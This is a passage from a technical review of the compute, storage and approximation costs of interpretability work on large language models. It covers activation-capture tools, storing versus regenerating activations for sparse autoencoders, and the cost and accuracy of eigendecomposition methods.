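This design is meant to keep the model from waiting for a slower component. The buffers can absorb temporary differences in speed, but they would eventually fill if the disk were always slower than the model.

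Goodfire reports capturing activations for 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. It says ten machines can process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, or 476 GPU-hours, and estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week. It doesn't report the server's speed without capture, so the slowdown is unknown. Compressing the activations to 33 TB saved less than a quarter of the space.

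At this speed, one layer produces about 200 MB of 16-bit activations per second on each machine, which an ordinary solid-state drive can handle. Capturing all 61 layers would produce about 12 GB per second, which is near or beyond the limit of even a very fast drive. The pipeline would then need many drives per machine, or the GPUs would have to summarise the activations before sending anything out.

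### Tools for other researchers

Goodfire's modification serves one workflow. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in released in 2026, offers similar activation capture on vLLM without changing the server's code. It supports tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs, and data parallelism runs several copies of a model on different requests.

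vLLM-Lens finds each request's rows in the merged table using vLLM's own list of where each request starts and its identifier for each request. A researcher can therefore save activations for one request while altering those of another in the same pass. The plug-in captures the residual stream on only one GPU of each tensor-parallel group, since the others hold identical copies, but alterations have to run on every GPU in the group because they change the rest of the computation. It then moves the captured activations to main memory, compresses them without loss, and attaches them to the server's response.

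vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of other tools on a single GPU. Each tool ran 1,000 prompts through the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular library for interpretability research. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

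The developers had tuned their plug-in on the same computing cluster, which may have favoured it. They also say a newer version of nnsight closes most of the gap. In a provisional test, the newer version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The test measured text generation, where inference servers have a particularly large advantage over simpler libraries, so the ratios would probably be smaller for prefill alone.

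They also ran three lie-detection probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on 371 samples with models of up to a trillion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time for the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
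| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

The plug-in therefore works at Kimi K2's scale, but a run of a few minutes is too short to predict how fast it could collect billions of activations. It also handles only the residual stream, so an analyst who wants attention maps or the inner coordinates of an expert has to write extra code.

nnsight is more flexible. The analyst writes ordinary Python that reads or changes any internal value, and the library runs each instruction when the model reaches the matching point. In November 2026, nnsight was at version 0.8.4 and included support for vLLM. The vLLM-Lens benchmark used version 0.6.3, so its tenfold advantage may no longer hold.

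The same code can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a computing centre at the University of Illinois, and researchers can now use it for free. For a model split by tensor parallelism, *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a different solution from Goodfire's. Each GPU in the group receives the analyst's full instructions but manages only its slice of the parameters, and the system gathers the results in one place before returning them.

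The largest model on the home page of NDIF's remote service, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, is Llama-3.1-405B, which has less than half as many parameters as Kimi K2. Remote access suits experiments on a modest number of prompts better than bulk collection, because downloading 33 TB over a one-gigabit connection would take about three days, even if the service allowed it.

vLLM's developers have also added their own way to extract activations, which reuses machinery for speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models read the large model's activations, so the server already had a path for delivering them. vLLM now sends the activations to a dummy draft model that stores them in its cache instead of computing anything, and another component writes the cache to disk. In the official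 example, vLLM runs with prompt chunking switched off, so each text arrives in one piece.

This feature covers the activations that pass between layers. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, which presents a rival tool, calls the feature a real step forward but says that the rival captures more kinds of values. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents another plug-in, which can also read attention heads.

Many researchers have avoided the problem by generating text in vLLM and then running it through the model again in a simpler library that allows hooks. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether generated code is correct, takes this approach and warns that differences between the two programs can affect the model's internal computations. The replayed activations may therefore differ slightly from those that produced the text. The discrepancy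 should hardly affect a covariance over billions of tokens, but it could matter for a detector that depends on small differences in a single answer.

### Storing everything

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest case for storage. The Google DeepMind team trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, covering three sites in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. They saved activations as 32-bit numbers, so 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 TB). Activations from all sites and layers of both models took up about 17 PiB, and extra tokens and other models brought the total to about 20 PiB.

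The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain autoencoders and try different sparsity levels without running Gemma again. They acknowledge that regenerating is better if disk space is limited or disks are slow. It is also better if researchers know all the training settings in advance, because they can then train every autoencoder during a single pass of the model.

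Fast disks are important because an autoencoder is small and trains quickly. On eight of Google's TPU chips, an autoencoder with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to train on a batch of 4,096 activations. At the width of Gemma 2 9B, that training run reads about 1.3 GB per second. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers that read the data once and passed it to several runs, so that each run didn't have to read it separately. If one run fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

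### Regenerating through a shuffled buffer

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B without saving activations in advance, because the team lacked the necessary storage and disk speed. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation takes up about 8,000. The language model instead fills a buffer with activations, and the autoencoder trains on them in random order. When the autoencoder has used half of the buffer, the model refills it and the program reshuffles the contents. Shuffling prevents a batch from consisting mostly of activations from neighbouring tokens, which are similar.

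With this method, a single A100 GPU can train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model. He et al. estimate that saving the activations first would require about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of 500 MB/s. The storage estimate looks low, because 2 TB holds only about 250 million activations from a model this size. At that size, activations for the 4 billion tokens that Lieberum et al. used for their smallest dictionaries would take up 33 TB.

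The main disadvantage is that Llama has to process the text again for each separate training run, even if the team only wants dictionaries of two sizes at the same site. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders that supports both methods, and reports that saving activations is much more efficient once training uses them several times. The two teams therefore disagree partly because their circumstances differed. Google had petabytes of disk space and planned hundreds of training runs, while He and colleagues wanted a method that a university group could afford.

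### Replaying a smaller buffer

Both teams assumed that an autoencoder should see a fresh activation at nearly every step. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested that assumption in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* by fixing the total number of activations shown to the autoencoder and varying how many were unique. In the most extreme runs, the autoencoder went through the same buffer 128 times.

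The main experiment used layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B and ordinary web text, with 96 runs covering every combination of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight buffer sizes. Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance, the share of the variance in new activations that the autoencoder reconstructs. For each dictionary size and training budget, the table shows the smallest tested buffer whose explained variance came within 0.005 of the best, with the reduction in storage in brackets.

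| Dictionary size | Budget of 128 million | Budget of 640 million | Budget of 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) |

Training on a very small buffer lowered explained variance. With a budget of 128 million activations and a dictionary of 32,000 features, replaying one million activations 128 times gave 0.587, compared with 0.661 for fresh data. Above a certain buffer size, though, more unique activations barely helped. At the largest budget, that size doubled each time the dictionary doubled. The smallest dictionary needed 153 GiB of activations instead of 9.5 TiB, and the largest needed 1.2 TiB.

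The researchers also fitted a formula for the value of repeated data. If $N$ is the training budget and $U$ is the number of unique activations, then the run is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

fresh activations. Here $R$ is the number of repeats, and $R^{*}$ controls how quickly they lose their value. The fitted parameters give an $R^{*}$ of about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, assuming that the formula counts dictionary size in thousands, which matches the published results. For the smallest dictionary, 20 million activations used 64 times are worth about 465 million fresh ones. The fitted law predicts that this costs about 0.009 of explained variance, but the measured loss was below 0.005. The law is similarly cautious in half of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, where it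 recommends a larger buffer than the experiments required.

The pattern held in two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and for two other types of autoencoder. With a dictionary of 32,000 features and a budget of 640 million, storage fell 8-fold for mathematical text and 16-fold for Python code.

Explained variance is a narrow measure, so Koriagin and colleagues also ran other tests on 24 of the autoencoders. Accuracy at predicting properties of text from a few features hardly changed with buffer size. Scores for how well a language model could explain the features changed only modestly, but for the two larger dictionaries they did not approach their best values until the buffer held 160 million activations, two to four times the size selected using explained variance. These two dictionaries got worse with more unique data on feature absorption,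 a fault in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general feature should cover.

The claim of an 8-fold to 64-fold reduction depends on the tolerance. Halving the tolerance reduces the saving for the largest dictionary at the middle budget from 8-fold to 4-fold. Each result also comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance, and the experiments did not measure running time.

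Rare features are a more serious concern. If a feature appears independently with probability $p$ per token, a buffer of $U$ activations misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, a buffer of 20 million misses it 82% of the time, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would contain it about 13 times on average. Replaying the buffer cannot teach the autoencoder a feature that the buffer lacks. The omission would barely affect explained variance, which averages over all tokens. A dictionary of 16,000 features probably has no room for such a rare feature anyway, but one with millions might, and the study did not test a dictionary that large.

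The largest budget was also less than half of Goodfire's 3 billion tokens. If the buffer kept doubling with the dictionary, a 262,144-feature dictionary for Kimi K2 would need about 320 million unique activations. At Goodfire's rate, capturing them would take 51 GPU-hours instead of 476, and storing them compressed would take 3.5 TB instead of 33 TB. These estimates extrapolate to a model more than a hundred times larger, so testing several buffer sizes in a pilot run would be sensible before deleting the rest of the data.

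### When storing pays

Suppose that generating a set of activations takes $G$ GPU-hours at a price of $p_g$ per hour. The files take up $S$ terabytes, and storage costs $p_s$ per terabyte per month. An analyst who uses the activations $r$ times over $T$ months pays $rGp_g$ to regenerate them each time, or $Gp_g + STp_s$ to generate them once and store them. Storage is cheaper if

$$T < (r-1)\,\frac{G}{S}\,\frac{p_g}{p_s}.$$

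Goodfire's figures give $G/S = 476/33$, or about 14 GPU-hours per terabyte. GPU and storage prices vary widely, so the table uses round, illustrative prices rather than current quotes. The last two columns show how long the analyst can keep the activations before storage becomes the more expensive choice.

| Assumed GPU price per hour | Assumed storage price per TB per month | Used twice | Used six times |
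|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | 1.4 months | 7 months |
| $4 | $20 | 2.9 months | 14 months |
| $2 | $5 | 5.8 months | 29 months |
| $4 | $5 | 12 months | 58 months |

Whether to store activations depends as much on how often they will be reused as on the price of storage. An analyst who plans six training runs over a few months should store them at any of these prices, but one who needs them only once should not. The analyst can also delete the activations and recreate them later from the tokens of the original text, which take up only 12 GB at four bytes each.

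At the first row's prices, generating the activations for a single layer costs about $950 and storing them costs $660 per month, so a researcher's time may matter more than either expense. At the scale of Gemma Scope, storage would cost about $450,000 per month at the same price.

These prices also make it doubtful that Lieberum and colleagues' tenfold cost advantage for storage over regeneration applies generally. If their GPUs had performed as many operations per second as Goodfire's pipeline implies, processing 8 billion tokens with Gemma 2 9B would have taken about 350 GPU-hours, or $700 at $2 per hour. Storing 100 TiB would cost a tenth of that only if the monthly price per terabyte were less than $2 for 10 days of storage, or $0.20 for 100 days. Google's own disks may have been very cheap, or its method of regeneration may have been slow. The team warns that the exact numbers depend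 on the model and the infrastructure, and a group that rents cloud storage should repeat the calculation.

Storing activations is also less worthwhile if some of the saved layers go unused. One pass through Kimi K2 can produce activations for all 61 layers in little more GPU time than for one, but the compressed files would grow from 33 TB to about 2 PB. Saving them all makes sense only if the analyst would otherwise run the model separately for many of those layers. Analysts who need only covariances don't have to store activations at all, because they can discard each batch after adding it to the running totals.

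Compression extends the break-even time by the same factor as it shrinks the files. *CLT-Forge* reports that 8-bit numbers combined with a general-purpose compression program reduce storage by a factor of up to 3.6. According to *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), compression's effect on the finished dictionary is hard to isolate because training is extremely sensitive to small changes. In one test on GPT-2, changing one value in a million by the smallest possible step caused three-quarters as much disagreement between dictionaries as storing all the activations in a 16-bit format. Running the language model in bfloat16 reduced agreement between dictionaries by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points more than storing its activations as 8-bit numbers, though the difference in one of the three runs was within the paper's margin for a tie. If this also holds for larger models, 8-bit storage is a reasonable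 default for training dictionaries.

Replaying a buffer favors storing activations, because every pass through it counts as a use. For the hypothetical Kimi K2 dictionary, storing 320 million activations costs about $70 per month at $20 per terabyte. Regenerating them for each of the nine or so passes would take about 425 more GPU-hours, or $850 at $2 per hour. Storage is therefore cheaper at all the prices in the table, as long as training finishes within a few months. Koriagin and colleagues still recommend fresh activations when storage is scarce or the data distribution changes, as it does if the language model is still in training.

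## Which step dominates the cost

The decomposition is by far the smallest step in the most common analysis, which finds the spectrum of activations at one site. This is true even though its computation grows cubically with matrix size, which is where arguments for approximate spectral methods usually start. The decomposition becomes the largest step when an analyst joins many layers, repeats the analysis very often, or works only with weights.

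### One site, three billion tokens

The table compares four steps for the residual stream at one layer of Kimi K2. Every figure except Goodfire's 33 TB is calculated from published dimensions rather than measured.

| Step | Calculation | Operations | Working memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 2 × 32.6 billion × 3 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | about 1 TB (8-bit weights) | 33 TB if the analyst saves the activations |
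| Training a 262,144-feature autoencoder | 12 × 7,168 × 262,144 × 3 billion | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 60 GB plus buffers | reads 33 TB, writes 15 GB |
| Covariance updates | 2 × 7,168² × 3 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Eigendecomposition | 9 × 7,168³ | 3.3 × 10¹² | under 1 GB | 0.2 GB, or 29 KB for eigenvalues alone |

The first row uses the usual two operations per active parameter and leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. The 9 in the last row is a textbook figure for an algorithm that returns every eigenvector. GPU libraries use algorithms that need only about 4 to 6 times the cube of the width, so the table, if anything, overstates the arithmetic in the decomposition. Even at the table's figure, the decomposition takes no more arithmetic than running the model on 51 tokens.

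The order of the first two rows depends on how many layers the analyst studies. One set of forward passes can supply activations for every layer, but each layer needs its own autoencoder. Three autoencoders take more arithmetic than the forward passes, and 61 would take about 21 times as much.

### Correcting the ranking with benchmarks

Operation counts predict running time poorly on GPUs. In *Pipelined Dense Symmetric Eigenvalue Decomposition on Multi-GPU Architectures*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed the eigenvalue decomposition of a 49,152-wide matrix on eight A100 GPUs. NVIDIA's multi-GPU library took 200 seconds and the open-source library MAGMA took 218 seconds. Both ran at about 1.5% of the GPUs' peak speed.

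The algorithm is hard to run in parallel because it first reduces the matrix to tridiagonal form through transformations that each depend on the ones before. The classic version spends much of its time multiplying the matrix by single vectors, so the GPU does very little arithmetic for each entry it fetches from memory. A two-stage version first reduces the matrix to a narrow band, which allows larger matrix multiplications but then requires extra work to recover the eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues overlapped the stages so fewer GPUs sat idle, and finished the same matrix in 55 seconds on four A100s.

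SVD has similar problems. *Performant Unified GPU Kernels for Portable Singular Value Computation* (Ringoot, Alomairy and colleagues, 2025) describes a step that runs in a single thread block, which occupies one of the H100's 132 processors. This step matters less for very wide matrices, where the parallel part takes most of the time. On NVIDIA GPUs, the 16-bit SVD also ran no faster than the 32-bit one, whereas 16-bit arithmetic greatly speeds up the forward passes.

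Scaling the 200-second result by the cube of the width gives 0.6 seconds on eight GPUs for a 7,168-wide matrix, or about 5 GPU-seconds. Smaller matrices use GPUs less efficiently, so the upper figure in the next table allows for a tenfold slowdown.

| Step | Estimated GPU time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 476 hours | Goodfire's measured capture rate |
| Autoencoder | 37 to 80 hours | operation count at two assumed speeds |
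| Covariance updates | 10 minutes to 2.6 hours | 16-bit or 32-bit multiplication at about half of an H100's peak |
| Eigendecomposition | 5 to 50 seconds | scaled from the A100 benchmark |

The benchmarks narrow the gap between the forward passes and the decomposition from a factor of about 60 million to between 34,000 and 340,000, but they don't change which step dominates.

Disk speed can change the ranking of the other steps. Reading 33 TB at 2 GB per second takes 4.6 hours, so an analyst who computes the covariance from saved files may spend far longer reading them than multiplying matrices. Updating the covariance during capture avoids this wait. An autoencoder on one GPU needs 115 to 250 MB of compressed activations per second, but eight GPUs sharing the work would need up to 2 GB per second.

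Autoencoder training also moves a lot of data within the GPU. For each batch, the Adam optimizer reads every weight, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back all but the gradient. In 32-bit numbers this is about 105 GB, which takes 31 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed of 3.36 TB per second. The arithmetic for a batch of 4,096 tokens takes about 185 milliseconds at the faster assumed speed. Sparse kernels could cut the arithmetic time sixfold, to roughly 31 milliseconds, but the optimizer's memory traffic would then take just as long, so the whole step would speed up by much less than sixfold.

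### All layers in one vector

An analyst looking for directions that span the whole model might join the activations from all 61 layers into one vector of 437,248 coordinates per token. The covariance matrix of these vectors takes up 765 GB in 32-bit numbers, and decomposing it requires about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

With 3 billion tokens, the covariance updates would take the most operations, more than even this decomposition. They would need 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, about six times as many as the forward passes. The decomposition would take more operations than the updates only below about 2 million tokens. A spectrum from so few tokens would be unreliable, because a million tokens at this width give as much sampling noise as 16,384 tokens at a width of 7,168.

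The benchmarks change the answer here. The 200-second result scales up to 39 hours on eight A100s, or about 310 GPU-hours. The next table gives the corresponding estimates for 100 million tokens, which is enough to keep sampling noise fairly small.

| Step for the joined vector | Operations | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| Covariance updates | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
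| Eigendecomposition | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 310 |

The decomposition has the fewest operations but takes the most time. With the faster solver from Wang and colleagues, it would take about 55 GPU-hours and still be the longest step. On these estimates, it remains the longest up to about 1.5 billion tokens with the standard library, or 250 million with the faster solver. These limits are rough because the comparison mixes GPU types and assumes that the cubic rule holds far beyond the benchmark.

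Eight A100s could not run the job anyway, because together they have at most 640 GB of memory and the covariance alone takes 765 GB. Zhan, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Eigenvalue-Only Divide-and-Conquer Tridiagonal Eigensolver from Algorithmic Perspective* that a conventional solver needs more than 96 GiB for a tridiagonal matrix 65,536 wide. At the joined width, that would grow to about 4.6 TB. Their solver returns only eigenvalues, and its memory use grows in proportion to the width. At 65,536, it took 168 milliseconds on a 56-core machine, compared with 56 seconds for the standard low-memory method. On a tridiagonal matrix reduced from a real dense one, it was only about nine times faster. The solver also starts from the tridiagonal form, so the analyst still has to store the full covariance and reduce it first.

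A Frequent Directions sketch would avoid the covariance, but it would give only the leading directions. With 512 directions and a buffer of 1,024 rows, it takes up 1.8 GB and adds about 4% to the arithmetic of the forward passes.

### Spectra at every training step

Training already includes the forward passes, so computing a spectrum during training adds only the time for the analysis. Jha and Reagen timed this for GPT-2 on an RTX 3090, using covariance matrices 3,072 wide before and after the nonlinear function in all 12 layers. Each measurement took 14.4 seconds, including the transfer of activations between processors. Measuring every 1,000 steps added 1.3% to the training time, and measuring every 200 added 6.4%. Measuring at every step would add almost 13 times the training time.

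The decomposition accounts for only part of those 14.4 seconds. Using 5% of the tokens with the full decomposition reduced the time to 9.9 seconds, which suggests that about a third of the original time depends on the number of tokens. Using all the tokens with a randomised SVD took 10.3 seconds, so the exact decomposition accounts for at least 29%. Much of the rest may be overhead that neither shortcut removes. At Kimi K2's width, each decomposition would take nearly 13 times as many operations and each covariance update only 5 times as many, so the decomposition would probably dominate.

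The Shampoo optimizer provides evidence from larger models. It rescales gradients using roots of covariance-like matrices, and its usual implementation needs regular eigendecompositions. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on training at Meta, these eigendecompositions dominate Shampoo's overhead for large models. Engineers limit the work by splitting the matrices into blocks 4,096 or 8,192 wide, close to the width of Kimi K2.

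Doing the decomposition less often also saves time. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) describes a rule that recomputes the eigenvectors only when the old ones no longer fit well. A version without this rule took 20% longer. The rule was also slightly faster than a single warm-started iteration every ten steps, and reached a slightly better final loss. Warm starts are therefore not always the fastest choice, at least for training.

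*DASH* (2026) replaces the decomposition with repeated matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs better. This gives an optimizer the matrix roots it needs, but it doesn't give an analyst the eigenvalues. An analyst who wants only the participation ratio can skip the decomposition too. The eigenvalues of a covariance $C$ sum to its trace, and their squares sum to its squared Frobenius norm, so

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\lVert C\rVert_F^2}.$$

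For a 7,168-wide covariance matrix, this takes about 10⁸ operations instead of 3.3 × 10¹². Spectral entropy has no such shortcut, because it depends on every eigenvalue separately.

### Monitoring a deployed model

A monitor that computes a spectrum for each prompt can add very little computation or be prohibitively slow, depending on which matrix it decomposes. Running Kimi K2 on a 500-token prompt takes 3.3 × 10¹³ operations. Forming and decomposing a 500 × 500 Gram matrix at all 61 layers adds less than 1%. Decomposing a 7,168-wide covariance matrix at each layer would take six times as much arithmetic as running the model, even though the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

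The Gram matrices are small, so the monitor should process many at once to keep the GPU busy. *An Efficient Batch Solver for the Singular Value Decomposition on GPUs* (2026) tests a solver that does this on matrices up to 1,000 wide, a size range that NVIDIA's batched routine does not support. The solver was 1.9 to 8.9 times faster than another batched solver on NVIDIA's GH200. The 61 matrices from one prompt could be processed as one batch.

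Repeating the decomposition after every generated token takes much more computation. Once the text is longer than about 1,900 tokens, doing this at a single layer takes more arithmetic than running the model itself. If it is done at all 61 layers, the threshold falls to about 490 tokens. The monitor could instead measure each new activation along 256 directions chosen in advance, which takes under four million operations per layer, but it would then miss anything unusual outside those directions.

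### Choosing a method

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the widths of their closed frontier models or how much compute it takes to analyse them, so outsiders can't repeat these calculations for those models. The missing widths hardly affect the conclusion for a single site. With 3 billion tokens, a model would have to be about 670 million coordinates wide before the decomposition needed more operations than the covariance updates. If the decomposition ran a thousand times less efficiently, the threshold would still be about 670,000 coordinates.

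It is less certain whether forward passes or dictionary training takes more compute, because that depends on the number of active parameters and the size of the dictionary. This is hard to check even for an open model. Goodfire published how fast it captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, but not how long its autoencoder took to train.

| Situation | Cheapest adequate method | Largest expense |
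|---|---|---|
| Spectrum at one site, or at each layer separately | Running covariances during one pass, then exact eigendecomposition | Forward passes |
| Leading directions across all layers joined together | Frequent Directions during one pass | Forward passes |
| Full spectrum across all layers joined together | Covariance and eigendecomposition split over dozens of GPUs | Decomposition, up to several hundred million tokens or more |
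| Singular directions of finished weights | Exact SVD, using the thin factors for attention heads | Decomposition |
| Participation ratio during training | Trace and Frobenius norm of the covariance | Covariance updates and data transfer |
| Full activation spectrum during training | Exact eigenvalues every 1,000 steps or so | Decomposition and data transfer |
| Leading weight directions at every training step | Warm-started iteration with fresh random vectors and occasional exact checks | Repeated matrix multiplications |
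| One spectrum per prompt | Batched decomposition of Gram matrices | Forward pass |
| A check after every generated token | Projection onto fixed directions | Forward pass |
| More features than the model has dimensions | Sparse autoencoder | Forward passes for a few layers, autoencoder training for many |
| Curvature of the whole model | Lanczos with Hessian-vector products | Gradient passes and storage of the vectors |

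## What approximation does to the results

Several of the methods that need less computation return only the leading part of a spectrum, or compute a spectrum from a fraction of the text. Whether this is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. The participation ratio can still be estimated well without 97% of the eigenvalues if one extra number is known, but the entropy effective rank computed from the same truncated list can be ten times too small.

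### Keeping 256 of 10,000 eigenvalues

Suppose a covariance matrix has 10,000 eigenvalues that follow a power law: 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000. They add up to 9.79, and the first 256 account for 6.12 of that, or 63%. Liu and colleagues fitted similar power laws to parts of the spectra of their GPT-2-style models.

| Calculation | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank |
|---|---|---|
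| All 10,000 eigenvalues | 58.2 | 740 |
| First 256, treated as the whole spectrum | 22.9 | 75 |
| First 256 plus the exact trace | 57.9 to 58.4 | 373 to 895 |

The participation ratio is the square of the trace, or sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Truncation mainly affects the trace, because small eigenvalues contribute very little once squared, and the first 256 account for 99.8% of the sum of squares. An analyst can accumulate the trace as a single number while processing the activations.

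The analyst can also bound the error that remains. No missing eigenvalue is larger than the last one kept, $\lambda_k$, so if the missing eigenvalues sum to $r$, their squares sum to at most $\lambda_k r$. With $s$ for the exact trace and $q$ for the sum of the kept squares,

$$\frac{s^2}{q + \lambda_k r} \;\le\; \text{participation ratio} \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{q}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 3.66 and $\lambda_k$ is 1/256, so the missing squares add at most 0.014 to a $q$ of 1.641.

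Entropy can't be corrected this way because it depends on how the missing variance is distributed among the eigenvalues. The missing 37% could be concentrated in as few as 938 eigenvalues, each as large as 1/256, which would give an effective rank of 373. Spreading it evenly over all 9,744 missing eigenvalues gives 895, the upper bound, because equal shares maximize entropy. The trace is the same in both cases. Narrowing the range requires the rest of the spectrum or an estimate of $\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$, which stochastic Lanczos quadrature can supply.

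The repair also fails for flat spectra. If all 10,000 eigenvalues were equal, the same calculation would put the participation ratio somewhere between 10,000 and 390,625, even though the ratio cannot exceed 10,000 for a matrix of that width. The analyst can at least tell from the width of the interval that 256 eigenvalues are too few.

Sketching and sampling distort the participation ratio less in the 1/i example. A Frequent Directions sketch with 512 rows lowers each eigenvalue by at most about 0.011, so the ratio computed with the exact trace is between 58 and 63. Using only 16,384 independent tokens would lower the ratio by less than half a percent, according to the finite-sample rule from Chun and colleagues.

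### Approximations tested on GPT-2

Jha and Reagen compared approximate spectra with exact ones on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2. They used the same covariance matrices as in their timing tests, from before and after the nonlinear function. In one set of tests, they kept 5% to 50% of the tokens in a batch and fully decomposed the resulting covariance matrix. In the other, they used every token but computed only 256 or 512 eigenvalues, with randomised SVD or the Lanczos method.

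The table gives the percentage error in four measures: spectral entropy, the participation ratio, early enrichment and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Early enrichment measures how quickly variance accumulates across the leading eigenvalues, from 0 for a flat spectrum to 1 when all the variance lies in one direction. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the nonlinear function changes the shape of the spectrum.

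| Approximation | Entropy, before | Entropy, after | Participation ratio, before | Participation ratio, after | Early enrichment, before | Early enrichment, after | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| 10% of tokens | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| 25% of tokens | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 33.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
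| 50% of tokens | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 30.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Randomised SVD, rank 256 | 50.7 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 67.5 |
| Randomised SVD, rank 512 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 38.6 | 63.2 |
| Lanczos, rank 256 | 7.9 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 81.1 |
| Lanczos, rank 512 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 53.9 | 26.3 | 28.8 | 70.5 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that analysts who must approximate should drop tokens and keep the full decomposition. The table generally supports them, partly because of a mathematical limit. The participation ratio of 512 eigenvalues cannot exceed 512, but elsewhere in the study this GPT-2 design has a median ratio of about 1,000 after the nonlinear function. The error for a typical layer is therefore at least 49% unless the analyst uses the trace.

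Truncation cannot explain all of the error, though. Randomised SVD and Lanczos should find nearly the same leading eigenvalues, yet at rank 512 the participation ratio before the nonlinear function is off by 90% with randomised SVD and 4% with Lanczos. Doubling the rank also barely changes the randomised results. Squaring the eigenvalues once too often would produce this pattern, and is an easy mistake to make when software that takes the singular values of the activations is given the eigenvalues of their covariance. In the 1/i example, that mistake gives a participation ratio of 2.5 instead of 58, an error of 96% at either rank. The published figures can't confirm this explanation, but they are weak evidence against randomised SVD until someone resolves the discrepancy.

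The sampling error also doesn't fall steadily as the number of tokens increases. If the 16.7% error at 5% of the tokens came from finite-sample bias, the error should fall to about 9% at 10% of the tokens, 4% at 25% and 2% at 50%. The second figure fits well, but then the error jumps to more than 30%. Something other than the number of tokens must differ between those runs.

An approximate measure can have a small error and still be useless for comparisons. Before the nonlinear function, spectral entropy had a correlation of about −0.97 with the model's loss on held-out text at every sampling rate. Lanczos at rank 512 nearly matched this at −0.96, but with randomised SVD the correlation was −0.17 or weaker. After the nonlinear function, entropy and participation ratio both had correlations with loss above 0.84 in absolute value when Jha and Reagen used the full batch. With half the tokens,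 entropy was off by only 1.3% on average, but its correlation with loss weakened to −0.36, and the participation ratio's weakened to −0.24. With the low-rank methods, both correlations turned positive.

They attribute the loss of correlation to noise in the middle and lower parts of the spectrum. But such noise should fade as the sample grows, and the entropy correlation is no better with 50% of the tokens than with 10%. This again suggests some other difference between the sampled and full runs.

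None of these approximations saved much. With one measurement every 1,000 training steps, even the fastest lowers the overhead only from 1.3% to 0.9% of the training time, and Jha and Reagen call approximation irrelevant at this width. They saved memory without losing accuracy by computing only eigenvalues and handling one layer at a time, so the covariance matrices took 72 MB of GPU memory instead of 864 MB. At twice the width, the matrices take 288 MB with the same method.

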